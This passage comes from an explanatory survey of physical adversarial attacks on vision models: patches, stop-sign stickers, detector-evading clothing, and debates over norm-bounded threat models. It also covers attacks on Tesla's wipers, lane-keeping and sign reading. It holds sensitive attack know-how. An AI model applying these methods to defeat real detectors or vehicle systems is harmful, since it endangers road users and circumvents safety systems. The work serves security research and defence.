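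"Adversarial Patch" included digital tests in which patches were pasted at random positions into 400 photographs for each patch size. One white-box patch was computed on five ImageNet classifiers together and another on a single classifier, while a black-box patch was computed on four and tested on the fifth. All three were far more effective than a picture of a real toaster at getting photographs classified as toasters, though the black-box patch had to be large to work reliably. A patch disguised as a tie-dye peace sign kept much of its effectiveness.

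There is less evidence from physical tests. VGG16, one of the five classifiers, labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the sticker was placed beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. This was a demonstration, with no measured success rate. The patch also caused some errors in another company's phone app, which the researchers had not used to compute the patch, but only when the patch filled a significant part of the picture.

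### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, produced the image that most people now associate with the subject, a stop sign with a few black and white rectangles on it. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, looks for the change δ that minimises

λ‖M · δ‖ₚ + NPS + E[ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y*) ]

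M is a mask, a grid with ones where a sticker may go and zeros everywhere else, so multiplying by it erases any change outside the permitted area. The first term keeps the change moderate, and NPS again favours printable colours. In the last term, J is the classifier's loss for the attacker's target label y*. The computer averages this loss over pictures xᵢ of the sign. Some are real photographs from different distances and angles, and others have been altered by software. Tᵢ turns and scales the sticker to match the sign in each picture.

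To decide where to put the stickers, the researchers first calculated a change that could cover the whole sign, with a penalty that pushed it into a few places. Those places showed where the classifier was most sensitive. The researchers then drew a mask over those places, in a shape that could pass for graffiti or street art, and ran the calculation again.

"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" tested its attacks on two classifiers built for the study. One was trained to recognize 17 types of American sign and was 91% accurate. The other was trained on German signs, with American stop signs substituted, and was 95.7% accurate. The stationary test used 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet and up to 60 degrees. For the drive-by test, the researchers fixed a phone in a car, approached the sign on a straight track from about 250 feet at no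 more than 20 miles an hour, and classified every tenth frame. An attack succeeded only if the classifier gave the wrong label the attacker had chosen, which for the American stop sign was "Speed Limit 45".

| Altered sign | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole stop sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Poster changing the arrow of a right-turn sign | American | 73.3% | no result given |
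| Stickers in the form of graffiti lettering | American | 66.7% | no result given |
| Stickers in the form of abstract art | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers in the form of abstract art | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti lettering worked less often at close range, producing the chosen label in one of five photographs taken at five feet and nine of ten taken from ten feet or more. Some successes were narrow. In one photograph of the abstract-art stickers, the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 37% and "Stop" 31%.

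The researchers cropped each sign out of its picture by hand before classifying it, which made the attack look more effective because the stickers always appeared in about the same place and at about the same size. When they cropped the art-sticker pictures semi-randomly, the American classifier gave the chosen label in 70% of cases and the German one in 60%. The classifiers were still wrong in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

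### Cropped signs and whole scenes

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, objected that no application classifies neatly cropped road signs. A car's camera captures a whole street, so software has to find the sign before labelling it. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the published pictures and videos of the altered signs. Both detected every altered sign in the pictures. In the videos, the detectors found altered signs about as well as real ones, and Lu and colleagues considered this effect too strong to need a significance test.

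They gave several reasons for the difference. Cropping a sign to its edges and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle, which the attack was supposed to have overcome. The classifiers saw images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so a few stickers could affect a large share of the input. Detectors place their boxes inaccurately, so the pattern keeps shifting within the box. They can also use evidence from the sign's surroundings, which a tight crop leaves out.

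The objection refutes the claim that these particular signs would fool a detector. Other signs still might, because nobody had designed these stickers to fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN, and the experiment in effect tested whether the attack would transfer. Lu and colleagues claimed only that no one had yet produced a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

### Attacks built for detectors

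That changed within months, when the RP2 team announced a sticker attack on the YOLO object detector in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017). *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) gave the method and results.

A detector is harder to fool because it has many chances to be right. YOLOv2, the version they attacked, divides a picture into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. Many of them overlap the same object, and the software keeps the most confident and discards the rest. If a pattern defeats one box, another simply takes its place. The attack therefore has to minimise the highest probability of a stop sign in any box:

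J(x, y) = max P(s, b, y, f(x)), over every cell s and box b

The detector no longer reports the sign once that maximum falls below the detection threshold. The team also placed the sign at random positions and rotations while computing the pattern, because their early patterns failed as soon as the sign moved within the picture. They replaced the penalty on the size of the change with a total variation penalty, because the old one gave pixelated patterns that stopped working at a distance.

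The researchers filmed a full-size altered sign, starting 30 feet away and continuing until the sign left the camera's view. They designed the attack against YOLOv2 with full access to the model (a white-box attack), and ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to test whether the attack transferred. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

| Alteration | YOLOv2 indoors | YOLOv2 outdoors | Faster R-CNN indoors | Faster R-CNN outdoors |
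|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the sign | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Two rectangular stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

These figures weaken the argument that a majority vote over recent frames would protect a car, because YOLOv2 missed the sign in most frames. Outdoors, however, Faster R-CNN detected it in most frames. Faster R-CNN's detections also counted only at 80% confidence or higher, so a sign detected at 79% was scored as a success for the attacker. A car at 20 miles an hour covers 30 feet in about a second, so the videos correspond to the very end of an approach. Eykholt and colleagues state that they attacked the detector in isolation and that the effect on a complete control system was an open question.

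They also tried the reverse attack, with stickers that made YOLOv2 detect nonexistent stop signs on a cupboard and an office wall. From within ten feet, it worked in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) tested altered stop signs over a longer approach in *ShapeShifter*. They attacked Faster R-CNN with full access to its parameters, used expectation over transformation, and changed only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the word. In a car park, they set each printed sign beside a real one and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet away at 5 to 15 miles an hour. In 1,217 frames from three videos, the detector recognised the real sign every time and the altered signs once. In most frames it reported nothing where the altered sign stood, and in many of the others it reported a person or a sports ball. The detector reported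 objects at a confidence threshold of 30%, which makes hiding a sign much harder than a threshold of 80% does.

This is about as complete a success as a field test could give against one detector, but the attack did not transfer well to others. The researchers took 15 indoor photographs of each sign and ran them through seven other detectors. Six of the seven found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the version designed to cause any error. The version meant to look like a person transferred better, and two detectors found a stop sign in only one or two of its photographs.

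Chen and colleagues also printed a fainter version of each sign. The stronger "person" sign made the detector report a person in 87% of the indoor photographs, and the fainter one did so in 13%. Because of these results, they left the faint signs out of the driving test. They call their perturbations overt and think a trained observer might guess the purpose.

### Patterns that people wear or carry

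Unlike stop signs, which are flat and all alike, people move and vary in shape, clothing and posture. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a printed square, about 40 centimetres a side, for a person to hold in front of the body. They had full access to the detector, YOLOv2, and pasted the square onto photographs of many different people. They then adjusted the pattern to minimise the detector's highest score for the presence of any object, together with the printability and smoothness terms from the eyeglass work.

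On image files, the patch reduced the share of people detected to 26%, compared with 87% for a square of random noise. The share without a patch was 100% because the researchers took the detector's own output as the correct answer. They also filmed a printed version and reported that it worked quite well if the holder kept it in the right position, but gave no count. The patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

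Printing the same pattern on a shirt mostly defeats it, because cloth folds. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, modelled the folding. They filmed a person in a shirt printed with a checkerboard, followed the corners of the squares from frame to frame, and described how far each point of the cloth had moved with a formula called a thin plate spline:

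Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σ cᵢ U(‖p̂ᵢ − p‖), with U(r) = r² log r

φ and ψ are the coordinates of the point p. The first three terms shift, stretch and slant the whole shirt, as ordinary changes of view do. The sum adds bends around the tracked corners p̂ᵢ, and the numbers a and c come from fitting the formula to the film, separately for horizontal and vertical movement. The computer then averaged its attack over many such deformations. Against YOLOv2, with white-box access, the finished shirt succeeded 57% of the time when worn and 74% in simulation. The pattern by Thys and colleagues, printed on a shirt, managed 18%.

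Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, compared patterned patches with a plain grey one to separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering up a person's body. They computed the patterned patches on 10,000 photographs, pasted the patches over people in test images, and measured average precision for detecting people.

| Detector | No patch | Grey patch | Patch computed on YOLOv2 |
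|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 63.6 | 48.0 | 10.7 |
| YOLOv3 | 81.6 | 65.6 | 18.1 |
| Faster R-CNN (one version) | 82.2 | 50.0 | 21.5 |

Against Faster R-CNN, just over half of the total loss in detection performance came from covering part of the person with grey. The computed pattern still added a great deal. On image files, patterns computed on YOLOv2 also worked well against other detectors, though transfer in the other direction was weaker. On sweatshirts, the attack worked about half the time against YOLOv2 and much less well against other detectors, so most of the transfer was lost when the researchers no longer controlled the image.

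### Work up to 2026

Researchers have since extended these attacks to more surfaces and sensors. *AdvScene* describes clothing and camouflage designs that account for body pose, folding cloth and realistic texture. *AdvDyn* (2026) proposes a patch for infrared cameras based on emissivity, which is how readily a surface gives off heat. Transfer remains a research problem, and is the stated aim of both *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

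*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) cites evidence that gains measured digitally can still collapse in physical settings. One of the earlier attacks it compares, a black-box patch against object detectors, needed up to 110,000 queries and had not yet been tested physically.

The success rates given above for physical attacks on detectors all come from tests on YOLOv2 (2016) and Faster R-CNN (2015), so they are poor predictors of how a patch would affect a 2026 detector. Newer detectors make fewer mistakes on ordinary scenes, but similar gains in accuracy have not made classifiers resistant to designed inputs, and there is no obvious reason to expect detectors to differ.

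### What a passer-by would see

In nearly all of these physical tests, the researchers chose the network, had its parameters, and set the camera's position and speed. Those conditions are reasonable for testing whether an attack is possible, but an attacker outside the laboratory would control few of them.

The tests also scored single images, so their success rates can understate or overstate an attacker's chance of getting past a real system. If attempts were independent, the impersonations that worked in 16% of photographs would have about a 41% chance of succeeding at least once at a door that allows three attempts, and about an 83% chance at one that allows ten. With the confidence threshold that the researchers thought sensible, both chances would be close to zero.

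Every pattern that worked reliably was visible to any passer-by, partly because, as Eykholt and colleagues point out, a camera cannot register a change that is too faint. The designers relied on people noticing the patterns without becoming suspicious. For the road signs, they based this expectation on how common graffiti is, which is plausible for a few rectangles on a stop sign but less so for a 40-centimetre square of coloured blotches held at the waist.

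The word "imperceptible" is nevertheless still used for these results. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* warns in its introduction of changes to a stop sign that are "negligible to humans", but a page later describes its own changes as "large enough to be visible to the human eye". The success of visible stickers does not extend to invisible ones. In the *ShapeShifter* tests, even a fainter pattern that people could still see was much less effective.

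Adversarial training, a defence against these attacks, usually prepares a network for small changes spread over the whole picture. Brown and colleagues warned that such training may do nothing against a large change in one place.

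## The argument that norm-bounded attacks match no real attacker

The researchers who built stickers and patches dropped the limit on ε because faint changes rarely survived being photographed. In July 2018 Gilmer and four colleagues argued that real attackers had no reason to keep to the limit. One of them was Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to discover adversarial examples and to devise the fast gradient sign method. They criticised the large literature on defences for presenting resistance to small perturbations as an improvement in security. They did not object to studying the same perturbations to learn how networks generalise, or to the older research on spam, which had started from actual attackers.

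Their case has five premises:

1. A defence improves security only if it stops an attacker who might plausibly exist, so its assumptions have to fit at least one real system.
2. Nearly all the defence papers assume an attacker who receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only within ε.
3. Attackers of real systems have more freedom. They can usually choose their own input or change it visibly, and often they can get what they want without causing a labelling error.
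4. Even if an attacker did have to avoid notice, a norm is a poor measure of what people notice.
5. Many of the defences raise the error rate on ordinary inputs, and attackers can exploit ordinary errors.

They conclude that resistance to norm-bounded perturbations has no clear relationship to security, and that anyone who claims otherwise should name a system and an attacker. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, an empirical claim that could be false.

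### The standard rules

Gilmer and colleagues found the same rules, often unstated, in well over fifty papers. The attacker receives a picture x with the correct label y, drawn at random from the same source as the test pictures, and looks for the perturbation

δ* = arg max L(x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ < ε

L is the classifier's loss, so δ* is the permitted change that does the most damage. The defence's score is

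E[ 1( f(x + δ*) ≠ y ) ]

One minus the robust accuracy is the share of random pictures that the classifier f gets wrong after the attacker perturbs them. The attacker chooses the perturbation, but the picture is drawn at random. An attacker who can choose both is stronger than the rules allow.

Researchers can only approximate δ*, so a defence tested against a weak attack looks more robust than it is. By the time Gilmer and colleagues wrote, three papers had shown that 18 published defences were less robust than their inventors had reported.

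### Five kinds of freedom

To compare these rules with real situations, Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | None found; the usual candidate is a faintly altered stop sign |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Posting intimate pictures of a particular person past a social network's filter |
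| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | Disguising one member of a banned group to get past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the attacker's content | Spam that still delivers its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

In "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018), Gilmer et al. looked for a real product or service that an attacker could exploit only with an indistinguishable change, and "were unable to find a compelling example". An attacker may well prefer a fainter change, because it is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone discovers it. But if the faint version fails, the attacker can make a stronger change or start from a different picture, both of which the standard rules for norm-bounded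 attacks forbid.

Gilmer and colleagues did not find an example, but that doesn't show that none exists. They describe their scenarios as rough sketches by people who don't fully know the systems involved, and they accept that a realistic case might emerge later.

### Cheaper ways to the same end

Defence papers most often used the example of a self-driving car misreading a stop sign with tiny alterations. Gilmer and colleagues asked what somebody who wanted to cause a crash at a junction would do. That person could cover the sign with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it down. Knocking it down works in any light and from any angle and takes no knowledge of machine learning, whereas a subtle pattern takes expertise and may not transfer to the car's own network.

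Designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing and misleading signs even when there is no attacker. Wind blows signs over, some junctions lack the signs they ought to have, and pedestrians wear T-shirts with speed limits printed on them. A car must handle these cases to be safe, however well its classifier resists small perturbations, and handling them also gives it some protection against altered signs.

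This comparison slightly understates the subtle attack's advantages. A fallen sign also endangers human drivers, one of whom will probably report it, whereas a faint pattern could stay up for weeks and affect only machines. That would appeal to someone who wanted to harm automated cars specifically and repeatedly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars, though that would not deter someone acting out of malice.

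For face recognition, the literature's example was an attacker who wears the patterned eyeglass frames to impersonate an authorised person at a checkpoint. If a guard is present, the attacker has to fool the guard as well as the system, and a good prosthetic mask could fool both. The guard might also compare the visitor with the photograph that the system returns, which would reveal the impersonation at once. If there is no guard, the attacker doesn't need to look normal. Gilmer and colleagues find the case of an attacker from a banned group who tries to avoid recognition more convincing, but it doesn't fit the standard rules either. The guards have never seen the attacker's undisguised face, so it doesn't matter how much the disguise changes it.

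Malware authors have even less reason to keep a change small, because they can rewrite a program in any way that preserves its ability to do damage. They already encrypt the harmful part of a program and vary the code that decrypts it. Two defence papers nevertheless assumed an attacker who starts from a randomly chosen malicious file and changes only a few of the features that the detector examines.

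Cheque fraud is the clearest case in which an imperceptible change would hurt the attacker. An earlier paper had suggested altering a cheque so that a bank's machine reads a larger amount than the one written on it. But any teller who examined the cheque would still see the true amount, so the bank would reverse the payment sooner than it would with a traditional forgery, where the visible amount matches the amount paid. Gilmer and colleagues reject altered number plates for similar reasons.

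An imperceptible perturbation is most useful to an attacker when people see the input and would react to anything odd, but do not check how the machine read it. If nobody looks at the input, the attacker gains nothing by making the change invisible, and anyone who compares the input with the machine's answer can see that the machine is wrong. The tampered ballots described earlier fit these conditions better than any case Gilmer and colleagues considered, because the voter has to see an empty bubble and does not learn how the scanner counted it. However, that scenario appeared seven years later and is still hypothetical.

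### Why a norm measures perception badly

Norms are a poor measure of the one-pixel shift mentioned earlier. If a picture 299 pixels square is black on the left and white on the right, moving everything one pixel to the right turns one column of 299 pixels from white to black, so 897 colour values change by the full range of 1. By the ℓ∞ norm, the size of this change is 1, about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255. By the ℓ2 norm, it is √897, or about 30, whereas changing every value in the picture by 8/255 comes to only about 16.

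Raising ε until it allows such shifts would not solve the problem, because pictures at the same distance from an original can look nearly identical to it or obviously different. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* also tested two standard measures of image similarity and one based on a network's internal representation, and none matched people's judgements of when a difference becomes noticeable.

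A perturbation with a small norm can also change what an image shows. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that removing a few important edges can alter what people see while barely changing the norm. If a change within ε can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, a classifier that ignores every change within ε will wrongly keep answering "3". *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) showed that classifiers trained to resist norm-bounded perturbations were more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones, so a defence can score better on the standard test while gaining a new weakness. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that this training can make models too insensitive even when the limit on perturbation size is conservative.

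Few have disputed this part of the argument. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep-learning theory, calls the norm limit "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity".

### Attacking without changing anything

Gilmer and colleagues propose a check on any set of rules, called the test-set attack. The attacker submits unaltered inputs until the system misreads one. With an error rate of r, this takes 1/r attempts on average. All the defences they surveyed were vulnerable to this attack because none had a test error of zero. Defences that raised the error rate made the attack easier.

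Of the CIFAR-10 models described at the start, the best undefended model is 99.5% accurate, so an attacker would need about 200 ordinary pictures to find an error. The most resistant defended model is 93.6% accurate, so an attacker would need about 16. This attack works only if the attacker can use any error, and not if they have to get one particular photograph past a filter.

People without any training already fool image classifiers for fun. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. The pictures, which users had posted on Twitter, included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. People post only their successes, so the collection doesn't indicate how often the app fails, but it does show that the app's errors were easy to find.

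They also tested a defended classifier for MNIST's handwritten digits. Other researchers had repeatedly tried and failed to break this defence within its ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and drew a line across the digit at a random angle and position. They needed a median of six queries to find an error, and no knowledge of the model or its training data. In another test they changed only background pixels more than two steps from any bright part of the digit, and the classifier got every picture wrong. A person could still read the digits in both tests.

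Lines and altered backgrounds fell outside the defence's stated limits, and Gilmer and colleagues say that they expected it to fail. Carlini and colleagues argue that attacks outside a defence's stated limits are useful research but do not break it. The experiment shows that the defence gave little protection beyond those limits, at least on this small task. Simple changes can also defeat classifiers of ordinary photographs. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a software engineer's commentary on the argument, cites an experiment in which researchers shifted and rotated each picture at random ten times and kept the worst result. This reduced accuracy by 28% on ImageNet and 72% on CIFAR-10. The engineer advises developers to worry first about internet trolls "trying all sorts of stupid things to see what happens".

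### Goodfellow's dissent

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about what the test-set attack implies, and the paper prints his objection under his name. The others held that a classifier that makes mistakes over a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow answered that volume is usually irrelevant, and that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeat reliably and are shared by different models. For example, at a given ε the fast gradient sign method produces exactly one altered version of each image, and together these versions occupy zero volume in the space of possible images. Most undefended models still misclassify them with very high probability, and an attacker knows exactly where to find them.

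Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, developed the point into a stronger form of the test-set attack, in which the attacker finds one error and then repeats it. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate, an attacker allowed 10,000 submissions finds a mistake after about 50 pictures. Submitting that picture for the remaining 9,950 makes the classifier wrong on 99.51% of the total. Improving ordinary accuracy, as his co-authors recommended, only delays this. To keep errors under this attack to 5%, the classifier could misread only about one ordinary picture in 10,000. Adversarial training doesn't help either, because a model that never changes will repeat its mistakes. Goodfellow suggested models that keep changing after deployment, as a research direction rather than a finished defence.

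The damage this attack can do depends on how risky or difficult each attempt is. Someone who approaches a guarded entrance in different glasses every day risks arrest, so a low error rate is a real deterrent. But if the face-recognition system is on sale, the attacker can buy a copy and look for errors at home. Someone spreading fake photographs has an even easier task, because they can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts, see which ones the detector misses, and circulate those.

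Goodfellow's objection affects the choice of defence more than the account of the problem, because defences against small perturbations do not prevent repeated mistakes. Computed perturbations might still attract an attacker for the reasons Goodfellow gives, which are that they are predictable and can transfer between models. But the early MNIST experiments showed that the faintest ones transfer poorly, and ordinary mistakes can also meet Goodfellow's criteria. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) argues that attackers can exploit natural images that models consistently misclassify, and so do not need computed perturbations.

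### A toy problem and a minimum standard

Some defend the standard rules as basic research. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the inventors of the fast gradient sign method intended norm-bounded perturbations as a toy problem in their 2014 paper. If a change is too small to alter the correct label, a computer can score millions of altered images without a person labelling them. The inventors hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018, however, the best defences were essentially trained to improve the score itself, and their robustness did not seem to extend to other kinds of attack.

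*Position* (2025) calls even the toy problem largely unsolved. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, said in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that the field had written about 9,000 papers and that progress on its main benchmark had levelled off. He showed that the accuracy of one recent defence, from a leading security conference, fell from 92% to 5% after he changed a single character in the code used to test it. He also said that the standard demonstration, in which a network labels a cat as guacamole, "is not a real threat."

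Carlini still thinks the problem is important, because searching for failures as an attacker would is a good way to estimate how badly a system can fail. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search might find it. Catherine Olsson, in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), treats small perturbations as a proof of concept. They show that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on a classifier never making obvious mistakes. These are sound reasons to study the subject, and Gilmer and colleagues had themselves recommended presenting defences against such perturbations as contributions to machine learning. But none of these reasons involves an attacker who needs an imperceptible change.

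A more direct reply is that robustness within a norm limit is a minimum standard. Carlini and colleagues call the standard threat model "highly limited", but argue that a model which fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, because an attacker who may change a picture in any way may also change it slightly. *Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) adds that a norm is precise enough to permit a mathematical proof that no perturbation within ε changes the model's answer at a given input, so even attacks that nobody has invented yet cannot succeed there. "Looks the same to a person" is too vague for such a proof, and a second network trained to judge similarity could be fooled as well. Some methods also work for other kinds of change, such as rotations, where researchers can limit the angle instead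 of the pixel values.

The minimum-standard argument holds for an attacker who can edit the image file, but it is less convincing for one who can only alter a scene in front of a camera. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the standard rules are too generous in giving the attacker complete control over the input. A car's network might be vulnerable to thousands of pixel patterns that no object on a road could produce. The argument also concerns only the model, not the complete product. In addition, a defence that comes closer to the standard usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

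### Later versions of the argument

Some of the researchers who had built the field on small perturbations soon began to study attacks without a size limit. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest with no limit on ε, in which models had to tell birds from bicycles or decline to answer. Attackers could submit any picture that human judges unanimously recognised as a bird or a bicycle. A single confident error would defeat a model, and a model had to go undefeated for 90 days to win the main prize. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) also dropped the limit, giving the critics' reason that real attackers do not have to comply with it.

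Carlini asked whether the field had any real attacks yet in *Adversarial attacks that matter*, a 2021 talk at a workshop of the computer-vision conference ICCV. He judged research by whether it contained new ideas, attacked a real system and assumed a realistic threat model. Attacks on ad blockers met all three criteria. An advertisement's publisher wants it to get past the blocker and controls the image, but the reader still has to see the advertisement. For malware, he wrote in his slides that norm-bounded perturbations "don't matter". In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (2022), he asked of research on worst-case attacks, "Who even is the adversary here?", and called for more attacks and defences on practical systems.

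The fullest recent version addresses companies instead of researchers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* argues that most applications may have no immediate need for robust models, and offers a simple way to calculate when one is worth having. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that a robust model gives up. The two models do equally well when

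z = A × p

If 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to make no more errors overall than an ordinary model that is 95% accurate on clean inputs. This assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the robust model errs no more often under attack than at other times, and that all errors are equally harmful. It also ignores the expense of training the robust model, which can be 100 to more than 1,000 times that of training the ordinary one.

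Real defences fall well short of this. The most resistant CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 percentage points less accurate on ordinary inputs than the best undefended one, and only 75.28% accurate under attack. At these rates, it makes fewer errors overall only if attacks make up more than about 7% of inputs. In a comparison that Goodfellow cited in his dissent, one defended model was similarly worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

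The 7% threshold depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs, however. If one successful attack costs as much as 100 ordinary errors, the threshold falls to less than 0.1%. The paper recognises that costs can differ this much, for example when a fraudulent borrower moves the money to a country that will not return it. It therefore makes exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models many other businesses rely on.

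For everyone else, the paper's argument depends on how likely an attack is, which its authors estimated partly from their own experience. The paper considers white-box attacks on ordinary companies impractical because anyone with that much access has easier options. For example, someone able to alter a hospital scan undetected could more easily alter the patient's record. Attacks with partial knowledge are more realistic, but in one evaluation they succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. Companies can reduce the danger further without a robust model by restricting who may submit inputs, checking random samples of the output and retraining often enough that an attack soon stops working. But the paper warns that if a company strengthens everything else, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest way in.

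### Three predictions

If Gilmer and colleagues are right, the record of attacks on deployed systems should show three things, for as long as easier routes stay open:

1. Attackers use easier means. They cover, remove, disguise or forge things, or avoid the classifier altogether, and seldom compute a perturbation. Repeated use of computed perturbations where a cheaper method was available would count against the argument.

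2. Attackers do not hide their changes from people. Most altered inputs are obvious to anyone who looks, because the people who see them are accomplices, do not care or are not there. The argument would be in trouble if investigators kept finding changes that showed up only when they compared the altered file with the original. This prediction is the hardest to check, since victims may overlook such changes.

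3. Attackers live off ordinary errors. They try one input after another until something gets through, and then use it again. The inputs that work should resemble those that the same systems misread when nobody is attacking them.

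## Tests of attacks on cars in production

Nearly all the sign and clothing tests described so far used detectors that anyone can download. A production car runs software that its maker keeps secret, including the detector and the programs that use its output to decide what to display, when to brake and where to steer. Few research teams have tested attacks on such cars. The production cars in the tests below had driver-assistance systems, which warn the driver or do some of the steering and braking while a person remains responsible, and none was a driverless taxi.

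### A faint pattern inside a Tesla, and stickers in front of it

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), from the Keen Security Lab of the Chinese internet company Tencent, describes attacks on a Tesla Model S running software from 2018. The researchers attacked the car's automatic wipers, lane-marking recognition and steering.

Tesla's wipers depend on a neural network that uses pictures from a wide-angle camera to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely the windscreen is to be wet. The researchers first worked inside the car's computer, where they intercepted each picture and substituted their own. Because this was a black-box attack, they used particle swarm optimisation, which needs only the network's output. The method starts with 50 random noise patterns. In each round the network scores every pattern, and each one then moves towards a mixture of its own best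 earlier version and the best version found by any pattern. With the windscreen dry, the score rose from 0.0113 to 0.8204, and the wipers started wiping fast. The researchers could hardly tell the altered picture from the original.

A nearly invisible perturbation did change a production car's behavior. However, an attacker would need control of the car's computer to insert the perturbed image. The same researchers used that control to steer the car with a video-game controller, so an attacker who had it would have little need for the perturbation.

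To attack the wipers from outside, the researchers placed a television in front of the windscreen and recorded how the car scored the pictures on the screen. Random black and white dots barely raised the score, perhaps because the camera could not resolve them. The wipers turned on when the screen showed a texture that graphics programmers use to imitate stone or water. Tencent Keen Security Lab published the findings with a reply from Tesla, which said that drivers would not face this situation and that it was not a safety issue.

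The researchers also began the lane attacks with optimisation, looking for a change to the image that would make a lane line disappear from the car's map of the road. Strong changes worked, but weaker ones made almost no difference. On a real road, patches around the line hid it from the car, but the researchers thought a driver would notice even the smallest version. They concluded that Tesla's lane recognition was robust and guessed that the company had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

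Because the system recognised badly damaged lines, the researchers tested whether it would also accept marks that barely resemble a line. They stuck three small squares on the road at a junction. The car, which was steering itself, treated the squares as a continuation of its lane marking and entered the lane for oncoming traffic. The researchers do not describe optimising the squares or say how many times they ran the test. Tesla answered that a driver can override the system at any time and should be prepared to do so. This answer concerns who is responsible and does not dispute that the car followed the squares.

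### Tape, a projector and a printed advertisement

The security company McAfee also started with computed patterns and ended with something simpler. In *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), its researchers first designed stickers that made their own webcam-based classifier misread road signs. They then tested an altered sign on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both used a camera system from Mobileye, whose cameras were in more than 40 million vehicles. Four computed stickers made the system read a 35 mph limit as 85 mph.

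The researchers then removed stickers to find out how many the attack needed. A single strip of black tape about two inches long, which lengthened the middle bar of the 3, was enough. Many people who saw the sign did not notice the alteration. When the driver switched on cruise control with a double tap of the lever, the car set its target speed to 85 mph and began to accelerate. The researchers braked well before it reached that speed.

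Mobileye replied that a person could have misread the sign too, according to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*. That is fair, since the tape makes a 3 look more like an 8, though a driver would have other reasons to doubt an 85 mph limit on a 35 mph road. A 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera did not make the mistake, although McAfee tested it only briefly. McAfee called its own work "highly academic at this time". Missy Cummings, then a robotics professor at Duke University, told Fortune (2020) that the weakness was not specific to Tesla or Mobileye.

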